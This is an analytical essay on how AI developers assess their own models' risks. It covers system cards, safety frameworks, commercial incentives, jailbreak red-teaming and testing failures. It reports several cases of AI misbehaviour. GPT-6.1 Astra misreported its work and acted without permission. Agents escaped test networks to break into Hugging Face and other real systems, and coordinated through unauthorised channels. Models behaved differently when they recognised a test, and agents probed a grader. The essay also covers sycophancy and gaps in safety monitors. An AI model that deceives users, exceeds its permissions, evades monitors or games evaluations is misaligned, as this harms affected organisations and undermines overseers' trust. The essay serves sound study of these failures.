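A system card covers one launch. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published with the model on 3 September, is far longer than the GPT-4 card. Besides catastrophic risk, it reports on training data, OpenAI's own use of the model, conversations about self-harm, protections for teenagers, medical answers and resistance to jailbreaks. The tests for the three tracked categories come near the end.

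Cards now include some outside results, which show trade-offs that a developer might prefer to leave out. SecureBio found that Astra, with its safeguards on, refused 82.9% of the biological requests it should refuse, up from 66.2% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. But Astra also answered fewer harmless requests, 95.3% compared with 99%. These figures appear in OpenAI's summary, next to its own results.

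Trends are hard to follow from the cards. OpenAI warns that scores from older cards are generally not comparable with new ones, because it keeps changing its tests, grading and policies. It slightly changed the scoring of ExploitBench, the benchmark on which Astra got 100%, and says this raised scores a little. It also retires tests that have become too easy. These changes are sensible, but they mean that an outsider who wants to compare models over two years mostly has to rely on the comparisons OpenAI chooses to print.

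A card can also change after publication, so people who read it only on launch day can miss important caveats. OpenAI revised Astra's card on three days in September and listed the changes at the top. In one revision, it corrected medical scores that had come from a wrongly configured test. In another, six days after the launch, it clarified how Astra's training related to the experiment in which OpenAI planted tempting targets near difficult hacking tasks and Astra never went after them. OpenAI also added that seeing no failures in its alignment tests did not prove the model reliable in other settings.

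A system card describes a model when customers get it, but a developer may use a powerful model internally for months before that, or never release it at all. Anthropic's risk reports cover the company's models together. Each report describes how each kind of disaster could happen, what the models can do and which safeguards are in place, then makes a case for how much risk remains. When Anthropic introduced the reports in February 2026, it planned to publish one every three to six months, with some passages redacted. Anthropic's policy has rules for these redactions, and for how to choose outside reviewers, when to involve them, how much they may see and what their review must contain.

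The reports make Anthropic's reasoning easier to criticise because they give readers specific steps to object to, rather than a bare assurance that a model is safe. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI policy research organisation GovAI, considers the reports and the roadmap valuable for transparency but notes that both still rely largely on self-reporting. In April 2026, for example, Anthropic announced that it had met two roadmap goals it had set for itself, which were to launch a set of ambitious research projects and to finish an internal report on how different rules for keeping user data could improve its safeguards.

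### From test result to release: GPT-6 Astra

In August, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out that Astra had reached the Critical level for cybersecurity. It had come to that conclusion only the night before, based on a few days of test results and experts' assessments. It then had to find out whether Astra had actually reached that level.

The newest models had solved nearly everything in the older tests, so OpenAI switched to four public benchmarks and added two of its own. ExploitBench covers 41 known flaws in Chrome's V8 component. A model gets five attempts at each flaw and earns full marks if any attempt ends with the model running its own code on the target. A model can therefore score 100% even if some of its attempts fail. If each attempt had an independent 50% chance of success, the model would still score about 97% (1 − 0.5⁵).

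OpenAI also had direct evidence that memory had helped Astra. In one task, the model failed to exploit the flaw it had been given, which dated from 2023, then recalled a different flaw from 2024 and used it to break in. Either route would serve an attacker, but only exploiting the given flaw would test whether the model can work out a new attack.

Memorization is less likely to explain some of the other results. In SRE-Bench, a model has to work out what compiled programs do without seeing their source code. The programs were written privately for the benchmark. Given four tries, Astra solved 99.2% of the tasks and Sol solved 68.7%. OpenAI's Sandbox Bench has 22 challenges based on the kinds of software OpenAI uses internally, including some that help confine a model. Nearly all of the software flaws in the challenges were unknown to the public. Astra solved ten challenges and Sol solved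 one.

The most realistic tests took many hours each. OpenAI's security experts gave Astra a goal, a target's source code, ordinary research tools and up to 64 helper agents. The experts supervised for safety but were not allowed to suggest ideas. Astra needed 29 hours to break through a browser's defences. The experts then noticed that this copy lacked some of the official release's protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to that release, which took another 12 hours. Astra also took control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours.

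Irregular's results were more mixed. In its tests on real software and hardware, Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges and Sol solved 34, but Irregular saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. This difference matters because both conditions for the Critical level are about hardened targets. OpenAI withheld the names and settings of the products it had tested because they might still be vulnerable. That is a good reason, but without those details outsiders can't tell whether Irregular's targets were harder or whether Astra had less time or worse tools in Irregular's tests.

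No score determined the rating; OpenAI wrote that it believed Astra met the Critical threshold. It seems to have chosen the more cautious rating when in doubt, since its published evidence of success against hardened products covered only one browser and one operating system, while the threshold's first condition refers to "many". A later result from Britain's AISI fits the higher rating. *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that both models succeeded in every completed run with their cyber safeguards off.

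In biology, OpenAI does use numerical thresholds, which it calls "indicative thresholds". In one test, a model must predict how well three bat coronaviruses can enter cells through a protein that many mammals share. OpenAI set the threshold at a score of 0.75 after internal discussion and a survey of 14 outside experts. Astra scored 0.42, and a version that OpenAI had trained not to refuse requests scored 0.45. Both scores are well below the threshold, but OpenAI admits that the threshold was difficult to set.

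A precise threshold is also useful only if the test behind it is sound. In an older biology test, the model had to pick out which of five designed proteins would bind to a target, without being told how many would. But one of the test's settings had a name that included "single_true", and some interim versions of the model inferred from it that only one protein would bind. OpenAI found this by reading the transcripts. Astra had scored zero on the test anyway, and OpenAI has retired it, partly because of this flaw.

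Once OpenAI had rated Astra as Critical, it had to show that its safeguards were strong enough. Its staff wrote an internal safeguards report, which the Safety Advisory Group used for its recommendation and the leadership for its decision. The public got a summary, without details that might help attackers. According to the summary, the protection has several layers:

- OpenAI can make Astra's trained refusals stricter for accounts that look risky.
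- A fast classifier picks out conversations about hacking or biology and passes them to a second model, which reasons about them and can block an answer.
- In higher-risk uses, another classifier watches the model's internal activity for signs of a harmful answer and pauses the text while a further check takes place.
- A separate monitor watches for unauthorised actions by Astra itself and can stop the conversation.

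OpenAI lists gaps in the last of these. The monitor runs alongside the agent instead of approving each step first, so Astra can do damage before the monitor reacts. For some requests from outside software, OpenAI cannot link the separate steps into one history or stop the work automatically.

OpenAI then attacked the safeguards itself. One part of its automated red-teaming used about 200,000 hours of computing on a standard AI chip, equivalent to running one chip for almost 23 years. It found new jailbreaks that got Astra to help with attacks, and OpenAI added countermeasures. The four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreak that met OpenAI's criteria for a serious one, which were that it had to unlock forbidden help and leave the model able to do the work well. These criteria are reasonable, since a jailbreak that makes the model incompetent is of little use to a criminal. But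 OpenAI wrote them, so the finding doesn't mean that the organisations found no jailbreaks at all.

The restrictions on Astra also depend on the user. Approved defenders can apply for a setting called Daybreak Blue, in which Astra completes 92% of OpenAI's test requests to demonstrate that a flaw is exploitable, compared with 2.4% without it. So OpenAI's judgement that the remaining risk was acceptable depends partly on how well the company checks who the defenders are.

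The ratings have since gone up again. In September OpenAI found that Astra could fix 32 of 41 real bugs from its research experiments, which was still below its threshold for High in AI self-improvement. Eleven weeks later, OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), as quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026), rated the new Astra Critical in cybersecurity, High in biology and now High in self-improvement. OpenAI had never before released a model rated High in self-improvement. Mowshowitz, a writer who reviews these cards in detail, gave OpenAI credit for admitting this but expected its extra precautions to fall short in a case where they mattered.

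### The model that OpenAI shelved

Between those two releases, OpenAI cancelled the release of another model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October in ChatGPT and in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) broke the news in the Wall Street Journal on 28 September. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks without help, but OpenAI's researchers raised concerns during internal testing. Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, said that the model had got worse in two respects. It was not always honest with users about what it had or had not done. It also pressed ahead with tasks without asking permission, and sometimes used outside tools and services even when that might be unsafe. *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn't Quite Meet the Bar'* (Ray, 2026) reported that OpenAI confirmed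 the decision and said the model "didn't quite meet the bar".

This is good evidence that self-assessment can stop a release. OpenAI gave up a more capable product within weeks of its planned launch and publicly admitted that the model deceived users. It had no obvious reason to invent such a story. The case is also evidence against the common suspicion that internal safety teams can only delay a product or add warnings to it, since the concerns prevailed here, unlike at Google in 2020, where managers overruled the people who raised them.

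Zeff calls the cancellation a rare case, and one announced cancellation doesn't show how often developers have had similar doubts and gone ahead. OpenAI's loss was also limited, because it had stronger models on the way. It published a card for GPT-6.1 Terra, a different model in the same series, on 26 October, and one for GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November, seven weeks after the cancellation. A developer with no successor in preparation would find the same decision much harder.

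Outsiders could verify that OpenAI had confirmed the cancellation, that a named executive had given reasons for it, and that the model was not released in October. They couldn't repeat the tests, because the public never got access to GPT-6.1 Astra. They also couldn't compare the result with a published limit, because deception and acting without permission are not among the framework's three tracked categories and so have no High or Critical level. OpenAI set "the bar" itself, and outsiders couldn't tell how far the model fell short of it. Cancelling a release also doesn't settle whether the company's own staff may use a model.

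The missing numbers became more important in November, when OpenAI said that GPT-6.2 Astra did about as well as the original Astra on most alignment tests but was more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on its work. This seems similar to the dishonesty that contributed to OpenAI's decision not to release GPT-6.1 Astra, yet OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. The newer model's fault may well have been much milder. To check, an outsider would need both models' scores on the same test and the threshold at which OpenAI withholds a model.

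## Why might a company understate the risks of its own model?

OpenAI wanted to sell both GPT-6.1 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, and it also decided which of them was safe enough to release. A company in that position can benefit from a low estimate of risk even if everyone making it is honest. The company collects the profit from an early release, while strangers would suffer most of the damage if something went badly wrong. Economists call this kind of harm an externality, and factory smoke is the standard example.

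### A worked example

Suppose a developer has finished a model and can either release it now or spend a few more months on tests and safeguards. Releasing now brings an extra profit, G, but also a probability, p, of a serious harm that the extra months would have prevented. That harm would cost society L, and the developer would bear only a share, s, of the cost through lawsuits and lost business. Waiting is better for society if the expected harm, pL, exceeds G, but it is better for the developer financially only if spL exceeds G.

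The following figures are invented. Let G be $200 million, p 1%, L $50 billion and s 10%.

| | Society | Developer |
|---|---|---|
| Gain from releasing now | $200 million | $200 million |
| Expected harm | $500 million | $50 million |
| Net result | Loses $300 million | Gains $150 million |

With the other figures unchanged, the conflict arises whenever p is between 0.4% and 4%. Society should wait if p is above 0.4%, but waiting is more profitable for the developer only if p is above 4%. In that range, a company that cared only about profit would release a model it ought to hold back. If p is 1%, the developer would have to bear at least 40% of the harm for the conflict to disappear.

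The example leaves out the people who would benefit from using the model sooner. If having it those months earlier were worth more than another $300 million to them, releasing now would be right for society too. The example also assumes that the company's leaders care only about money, which is often unfair to them.

This can explain a misleading risk analysis as well as a hasty release, because nobody can measure p directly. The evidence may leave a developer's staff unsure whether p is closer to 0.3%, which would permit the launch, or to 3%, which would delay it. The company can then understate the risk without falsifying anything. It can stop testing a little early, set a threshold a little higher, overrule a cautious committee or leave an awkward result unpublished, and each choice can look reasonable on its own.

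### Less time to test

In the spring of 2024, OpenAI's leaders set a May launch date for GPT-4o, the first big test of the safety framework they had published in December. According to a Washington Post investigation that the Sun Journal reprinted, some members of the safety team felt pressure to hurry through the evaluations in order to meet that date. OpenAI had invited employees to a launch party before the testing even began. The testers then fitted the evaluations into a single week. (Fortune (2024) put it at nine days. Both accounts rely on anonymous sources.)

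A member of the team responsible for the tests, also anonymous, gave the Post a more favourable account. A week was enough to complete the tests, he said, although the timing was "squeezed". The team had done dry runs and lined up evaluators in several cities. It had also agreed with the company's leaders that if the results were alarming, OpenAI would launch an earlier version of GPT-4o that had already been tested. But the Safety Advisory Group was warned that it would have little time to interpret the results. OpenAI denied cutting corners and promised to allow more time in future.

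The Post didn't report any dangerous ability that the tests had missed, and the staff had expected the model to pass. Still, testers need time to draw out what a model can do, so a hurried evaluation is much more likely to overlook an ability than to find one that isn't there.

A year later the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had cut testing further. The story was based on eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing* (2025), a summary on Investing.com. GPT-4 had been tested for six months, while testers of a newer model, o3, had only days. The sources said OpenAI cut testing to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI. METR, formerly ARC Evals, also had little time that February, when it received an earlier version of GPT-4.5 one week before the release.

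Johannes Heidecke, then OpenAI's head of safety systems, replied that the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness and pointed to its automated tests. That is a fair answer to part of the complaint, because automated tests do run faster and six months against a few days is a crude comparison. Automation is a poorer answer to the story's second criticism. According to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, OpenAI had promised to test specially trained versions of its models for abilities such as helping to make biological weapons, but had done so only with older, less capable models. Such testing takes custom data and outside experts, which makes it an obvious thing to skip when a launch is close.

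OpenAI also seems to have given its safety researchers less computing power than it had promised. In 2023 it pledged a fifth of its computing power to a new team working on how to control far more capable AI. *OpenAI promised 20% of its computing power* (Kahn, 2024) cites sources who said the team never received that share. The team's two leaders resigned in May 2024, and one of them, Jan Leike, complained publicly that safety had come second to "shiny products".

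### Changing the rules as models improve

A company that sets its own risk thresholds can also change them. OpenAI had said that it would not release any model with a risk above "medium", but Fortune (2025) reported that the company dropped this rule when it revised its framework in April 2025. Several safety experts praised the revision's clearer risk categories, while others, including the former OpenAI employee Steven Adler, were worried about the revision.

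Anthropic's change was larger and is much better documented. Its September 2023 framework committed it to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate protections in place before its models reached the next level of danger. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that commitment. Anthropic kept its existing protections but turned stronger ones, such as security that could stop state-backed hackers from stealing a model, into recommendations for the whole industry.

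The new version of Anthropic's framework also dropped the lower of two thresholds for AI that speeds up AI research. A model would have crossed that threshold if it could do all the work of an entry-level remote researcher at Anthropic. According to GovAI, Anthropic would then have had to make a positive case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. The new version's single threshold is close to the old upper one and applies to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the pace of 2018 to 2024, into one.

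Anthropic's old commitment had an escape clause from the first version, according to GovAI. The clause originally covered only an "extreme emergency", but the second version widened it to cover any rival that was about to cross one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent protections. However, the clause was in a footnote, and many people had understood the commitment as binding.

Anthropic gave three reasons for the change. First, the thresholds had turned out to be ambiguous. Its models passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but passing those tests didn't show that the risk was high. A long laboratory trial also gave unclear results, and stronger models already existed by the time such studies ended. Second, governments had moved slowly and become more interested in competitiveness than in safety. Third, a company acting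 alone couldn't meet some of the future requirements. The research organisation RAND had described the highest level of security it defined as "currently not possible".

An argument about rivals was behind all three. Anthropic wrote in the policy that if one developer stops while the others continue, the developers with the weakest protections will set the pace. In the invented example, suppose that rivals will release similar models anyway, so one company's decision to wait removes only a quarter of the danger. Waiting then saves society $125 million in expected harm but costs the company $200 million, so pausing alone is a net loss even for society.

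But every developer can use the same argument, and then nobody waits. If they all waited, the whole $500 million of expected harm would disappear, and each would lose much less than $200 million, because part of the loss from waiting alone is business that goes to rivals. Anthropic responded by promising to delay a very capable model if it had a clear lead, or if it had strong evidence that all of its relevant competitors were containing catastrophic risk. It admitted that it would often lack the information to know whether these conditions held.

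The most useful evidence about motive comes from Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy. In a personal post, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (2026), he writes that everyone knew under the old rules that declaring a model over one of the higher thresholds could oblige the company to pause, at great cost and, in his view, with little benefit to the public. He felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that the models lacked the relevant abilities and that the safeguards were on track. He was in a position to know, and he had little reason to invent an embarrassing detail about his employer. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable calls.

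Karnofsky's account implies that strict promises can make a company less honest about risks, because the more a finding would hurt the company, the stronger the pressure not to make it. He concluded that Anthropic should weaken the consequences so that its staff could report risks more honestly. The same facts could equally support having someone outside the company make the finding.

Mowshowitz reported in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many close observers thought Anthropic had broken its commitments, and that some now considered any such promise by a lab worthless. GovAI's researchers were critical at first but became more positive, because they had never thought a pause very likely and preferred an honest policy to one that Anthropic wouldn't follow. They still worried that other companies would use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without publishing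 anything in return.

Two later events give some support to Karnofsky's side. In October 2026 Anthropic, by its own assessment, met one of the public goals that had replaced the old commitments, almost three months early. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the goal was an internal method for finding jailbreaks that did at least as well as all the participants in its bug bounty, which pays outsiders to find weaknesses.

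Then, on 10 November, Anthropic declared that it had met its AI research threshold. Zinner (2026), in *Derived from Lagging Indicators*, found the statement in an amended prospectus, the document that describes a company to potential shareholders. Anthropic based the decision on its rate of progress and its expectations for future models. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, its newest released model, was dated one day earlier and concluded that the model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

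A company determined to play down its risks would be unlikely to declare a threshold met before any of its models had clearly crossed it. Karnofsky's argument would lead us to expect such an early declaration once declaring no longer forces a pause. Another possible explanation is that investors can sue a company that hides a serious risk in its prospectus, which gave Anthropic a legal reason to be candid there that it doesn't have in a system card.

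### Who can overrule a warning

An honest assessment has no effect if the people who want to launch can ignore it. Microsoft ran a trial of GPT-4 in India without the approval of its joint safety board with OpenAI. This may have been carelessness, but a partner could skip the approval step deliberately in the same way.

The current frameworks of OpenAI and Anthropic openly give executives the power to overrule, but Anthropic's makes one exception. If Anthropic wants to go ahead with a risky model largely because rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the risk report. This extra check is sensible because "others would do it anyway" is the argument that a company under commercial pressure will find most attractive.

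OpenAI's leaders did side with the people who raised concerns about GPT-6.1 Astra, but nothing in the company's framework obliged them to.

### What the public gets to read

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in March 2025, calling it experimental, and published its model card only about three weeks later. xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without a system card and published one only in August. In both cases people were using the model before they could read about its risks. Delays like these do not prove that a company was hiding something, but they suggest that neither company treated the safety document as a condition of the launch, and a document published afterwards can't influence the decision to launch.

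Showing that companies avoid whole subjects is harder. Strauss, Moure and colleagues (2025), in *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research*, tried to do this by counting papers. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, written at five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) and six American universities. With help from OpenAI's o3-mini model, they classified 1,178 of the papers as safety and reliability research. They then searched the titles and abstracts of all 9,439 for words connected with eight sensitive areas, such as medicine, finance, misinformation, persuasion and copyright. They divided credit for papers from several institutions according to each institution's share of the authors.

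Only 4% of the companies' papers dealt with any of these areas. Very few covered persuasion and related effects on users, and none covered addiction or relationships with chatbots, although there were already lawsuits over such harms. Strauss and colleagues at least partly blame commercial incentives. A company that studies how its product hurts people creates evidence that lawyers and regulators can use against it.

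The figures support this less strongly than the conclusion suggests. The universities' figure was only 6%, though they had no chatbot to protect. Outsiders may neglect these subjects because they lack data about real users, a problem the paper also criticizes, but if so, the low number for companies could also have causes other than profit. One possible cause that Strauss and colleagues mention is many AI researchers' belief that the greatest danger lies in future, more autonomous models. Companies also devoted a larger share of their papers to safety than universities did, 16% compared with 12%. The count left out system cards, where companies report many of their tests.

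Papers on accuracy problems, such as invented facts and coding errors, made up about 1.6% of the companies' output and 0.8% of the universities'. Misinformation papers were more common at universities, at about 1.5% of output compared with 0.5% for companies. The numbers are small, with only eight company papers on misinformation. But they fit the incentive argument rather well, because a customer who gets a wrong answer may cancel a subscription, while the victims of a disinformation campaign are mostly not customers.

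### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that campaigns against large-scale risks from AI, tries to offset commercial pressure with "reputational pressure" by publicly grading companies. For the summer edition of its *AI Safety Index* (2026), its staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June 2026 from published documents, press reports, benchmark results and a survey of the companies. The evidence covered 37 indicators in six areas. Seven outside experts, including the computer scientist Stuart Russell, graded the areas they knew about and decided for themselves how to weight each indicator. The institute averaged their grades on the American scale, where an A is worth 4 points and an F is worth 0.

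| Company | Overall | Score | Risk assessment | Safety framework |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | 2.66 | C+ | B- |
| OpenAI | C | 2.28 | C+ | C+ |
| Google DeepMind | C | 2.01 | C+ | C |
| Meta | D+ | 1.32 | D+ | C- |
| Z.ai | D- | 0.88 | F | D- |
| Alibaba Cloud | D- | 0.87 | F | D- |
| xAI | F | 0.65 | D- | D |
| DeepSeek | F | 0.47 | F | F |
| Mistral | F | 0.33 | F | F |

The reviewers' finding most relevant to motive was that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had all weakened or abandoned earlier pledges to pause on their own if a model came close to a danger line. Some had made their remaining pledges depend on what competitors do. One reviewer blamed Anthropic's retreat for undermining safety frameworks "across the board". Because all four companies loosened their pledges, competition is a likelier explanation than the quirks of one company's policy.

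The grades themselves need more caution. The institute admits that it can't verify what companies tell it and often can't distinguish a company with poor practices from one that publishes little. Some indicators also reward agreement with the institute. Companies get credit for answering its survey and for endorsing a public call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until there is broad agreement that it can be done safely. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* noted that several of the reviewers are well known for arguing that advanced AI is very dangerous. A panel of sceptics might have given quite different grades, although the same documents would still have been missing.

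The French company Mistral came last and objected that the Index penalises open models. Mistral releases its models' weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), so customers can run the models themselves and add whatever safety controls they need. It told Axios that open models, which anyone can examine, are a check on a few companies deciding in private what is safe for everyone else.

This is a reasonable complaint about part of the Index. One indicator is whether a developer prevents its customers from removing safety features through further training, which is close to impossible once they have the weights. The argument about concentrated power also deserves an answer, because outsiders can test an open model without permission. But openness doesn't explain most of Mistral's result. The company could have published a safety framework and answered the survey without closing its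 models, but it did neither. Alibaba and Z.ai also release open models and scored somewhat higher, though still poorly.

### Can reputation, the courts and customers fill the gap?

A defender of self-assessment could accept the worked example and dispute only the 10% figure. If a disaster would ruin a developer's reputation, bring lawsuits and drive away its customers, the developer might bear most of the harm, and its interests would match society's.

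Concern for reputation clearly has some influence on companies, and it works best on those that already want to look responsible. Karnofsky says the safety frameworks were meant to work partly through embarrassment. He credits Anthropic's with getting many departments to cooperate on blocking jailbreaks, which he doubts would have happened otherwise. The Index may have had a small, similar effect. Max Tegmark, who chairs the institute, told Axios that the survey was already influencing discussions inside companies. Five of the nine companies answered it, but xAI, which had answered every earlier survey, did not, and its grade fell.

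Damage to a company's reputation also depends on the public finding out that it was at fault. If criminals used an AI model to design an attack, investigators might never learn which model it was. A company that looks hard for dangers and publishes them can even end up with a worse reputation than one that never looked.

Courts can make a company pay, and the number of cases is growing. Families have sued OpenAI and Google over chatbots that they say encouraged people to harm themselves. Such suits give developers a strong reason to fix known problems and can make them less tempted to release a dangerous model. Liability works less well for rare disasters, because the victims have to prove what caused the harm, payment comes years after the profit, and a company can't pay out more than it is worth. Lawsuits also make it riskier to write things down, which can tempt a company to say little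 about its model's dangers. Strauss and colleagues describe secrecy about user data as an "economically rational" response to the threat of litigation, and they propose legal protection for companies that share such data with researchers.

Customers are the least reliable of the three, because they punish a company only for harms that affect them. They want a model that reports its work accurately and doesn't delete their files. They gain much less from safeguards that protect strangers, which sometimes annoy them. Karnofsky writes that to keep its filters against weapons requests running, Anthropic had to deal with complaints about wrongly blocked requests and customers asking for exemptions, among other things. When GPT-6 Astra became better at refusing dangerous biology questions, it also refused more harmless ones, and a paying biologist would notice only the extra refusals of harmless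 questions.

The share s is therefore fairly high for failures that hurt the user and low for harms to everybody else. The best-documented case of self-restraint fits this pattern. OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra because the model misled its users and took steps they had not approved, faults that would have driven away customers.

Anthropic's latest decision fits the worked example less well. On 30 November 2026 its chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that it had paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could keep up, according to Eadicicco (2026), in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. Nine months earlier, the company had withdrawn its promise to make such a pause. Anthropic may expect the pause to earn it trust, or influence over the laws it wants. The simpler explanation is that, contrary to the worked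 example's assumption, its leaders take harm to strangers into account even when the company wouldn't have to pay for it.

Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, the essay announcing the pause, that the danger from AI depends partly on whether developers are "willing (or required)" to hold a model back. A willing company can change its mind, as Anthropic did in both directions within a single year. Its competitors may not be willing, and if they keep releasing models, each month of the pause will cost Anthropic more.

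## What can internal testing miss even when it is done in good faith?

A developer willing to hold back a dangerous model still has to recognise that it is dangerous. Since 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic have published unusually frank accounts of problems their own tests missed, and in several cases the testing itself caused the problem. Most of the people involved were trying in good faith to find problems, so commercial pressure explains only part of what went wrong.

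### A flaw that nobody measured

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that was sycophantic, meaning that it flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. This is risky because so many people ask chatbots for personal advice.

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes how the sycophantic update passed the company's checks. During training, OpenAI had begun to reward the model for answers that users marked with a thumbs-up. This change and several others each looked beneficial alone, but OpenAI thinks that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The updated model did well on automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. But OpenAI had no launch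 test for sycophancy, so the testers' impressions were its only evidence of a problem, and it released the update on the basis of the good scores.

A larger trial would have reduced the random error but would not have revealed the problem, because the trial measured whether people liked the answers, and people often like flattery. OpenAI wrongly assumed that users' approval is a reliable sign of a good model. It relied on that assumption both to train the model and to check it, so the check could not expose the mistake.

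OpenAI's safety tests focused on other problems. Those that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, while the tests for deception and invented facts mainly tracked progress. After withdrawing the update, OpenAI promised to let behaviour problems block a launch even if the only evidence was indirect or came from testers' impressions. It did so at least once, shelving GPT-6.1 Astra in September 2026 partly because of the model's dishonesty.

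### Networks that were not sealed

Developers often test a model's hacking ability with the safeguards off, which is reasonable only if the test network is isolated from the outside world. In 2026 both Anthropic and OpenAI learned that their test networks had not been isolated.

Anthropic ran its Claude models on exercises built by Irregular, which also tested GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic told each model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but the machines were online. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) attributes this to a misunderstanding between the two companies, neither of which knew about the connection. The models broke into the systems of three real organisations. In the case Anthropic considered most serious, they got into a database with several hundred rows of a company's live data.

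Anthropic began looking for such cases only on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face break-in. It searched 141,006 test runs and found the three incidents by the next day. But the search relied on another assumption, about which runs could have reached the internet, and it missed some. Staff found a fourth incident in August while collecting records to share with METR for an outside investigation. Anthropic then scanned about 481 million records and found nothing else as serious.

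OpenAI's test network had no direct internet connection, and OpenAI (2026) still called it "highly isolated" in its first statement about the break-in. The company had wrongly assumed that the barriers would hold against models this capable. There were warning signs in late May, when an internal team saw an agent exchanging messages with others through an unauthorised channel, as well as cases of forbidden internet access. According to Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), a security tool raised an alarm on 27 June, but the staff on duty decided that the test could continue. In early July, after an outage, OpenAI repaired the affected system and restarted its tests, and within days the agents had broken into Hugging Face.

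OpenAI therefore had the important evidence about six weeks before the break-in, but the leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message channel or understand what it meant. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) adds that the company already had monitors that read its models' reasoning but did not use them on these tests. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in.

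Hugging Face detected and stopped the intrusion itself. According to unnamed sources in iTnews' *Its AI agent spent days hacking a company*, OpenAI noticed only well after that. OpenAI's own dates support this, since Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion publicly on 16 July and the alarm that started OpenAI's investigation came on 19 July.

### Scores that are too low

A test can fail to draw out everything a model can do. This error, called under-elicitation, can make a dangerous model look safe. Developers know this, which is why OpenAI reduced its models' refusals for the ExploitGym tests.

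The agents still went beyond what the test could measure. Each was supposed to work alone, but they shared discoveries and computing power. OpenAI says this let them do far more than any one of them might have achieved.

An invented example shows how large this effect can be. Suppose a break-in takes three separate discoveries, and each agent has a 1% chance of making each one. An agent working alone succeeds one time in a million. If 500 agents try separately, the chance that at least one succeeds is about 0.05%. But if every agent can build on a discovery as soon as one of them makes it, the chance is about 98%, or (1 − 0.99⁵⁰⁰)³. Testers who scored the agents one at a time would rate them as harmless.

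The models' test failures were also misleading, because they suggested a reassuring limit on the models' ability. ExploitGym has 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had solved before the incident, and 93% of the tasks the agents discussed in their messages were among those 198. The agents rarely gave up on an impossible task, and some tried increasingly risky ways to get the answer. Agents that used a very large amount of reasoning were the main cause of the incident, so a test with a small computing budget would probably have ended before the trouble started.

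Test results also depend on the software and instructions around a model. OpenAI later built a test of how readily a model attacks the surrounding infrastructure during ExploitGym. The attack rate could fall by a factor of more than 100 when the model ran with ChatGPT's usual instructions and software. That is good for customers, but developers may learn very little from testing the finished product about how the same model behaves in the laboratory.

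### Models that recognise a test

A model may behave better when it notices that it is being tested. Suppose a model misbehaves in 2% of real situations but never in a test it recognises. If it recognises 95% of tests, the testers will see misbehaviour in only 0.1% of runs, a twentieth of the true rate. Running more tests of the same kind would make them more confident in this underestimate.

The problem took a different form in Anthropic's incidents, where models behaved badly while treating the real world as a test. In the most worrying case, Claude Mythos 5's actions affected 15 real computer systems. The model repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation, despite clear evidence that it was not. In July, Anthropic largely accepted this explanation and called the incidents closer to an operational failure than a failure of the model's alignment. By September it had changed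 its mind and admitted that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based only on what Claude said.

To find out whether the stated belief mattered, Anthropic restarted the model from points in the original run and edited the evidence it saw. Clearer evidence that the systems were real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not change its behaviour much. The model stopped only when the evidence was unambiguous. Asking the model about its motives did not help much either. Mythos 5 was more willing to admit possible harm when Anthropic told it that no outside observer would see the answer.

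Anthropic then built a simulated version of the situation. Over 150 runs, Mythos 5 took at least one severely harmful action in 82% of them, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Claude Mythos 5.1. The lower rates are not clear evidence of progress, because in every harmful run the model had treated the situation as at least partly fake, this time correctly. Anthropic can't easily tell whether the newer models were harmlessly playing along with an obvious simulation or would make the same excuse on a real network. The automated tester was also trying to provoke bad behaviour, so the percentages are probably higher than they would be in a fixed exercise.

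None of this showed up before Mythos 5's release. Anthropic's earlier tests had never combined mixed signals about what was real with an exercise that had no permitted solution. It has since added such a test but expects that other gaps remain.

Some of OpenAI's agents recognized that they were in a test and tried to work out how it was graded. Many had already obtained the correct answer by cheating. But they had read a public description of the grading and inferred that the answer alone would not be enough, so they continued their attack on Hugging Face for days. OpenAI's version of the grader did not include the check they expected, so the extra effort gained them nothing.

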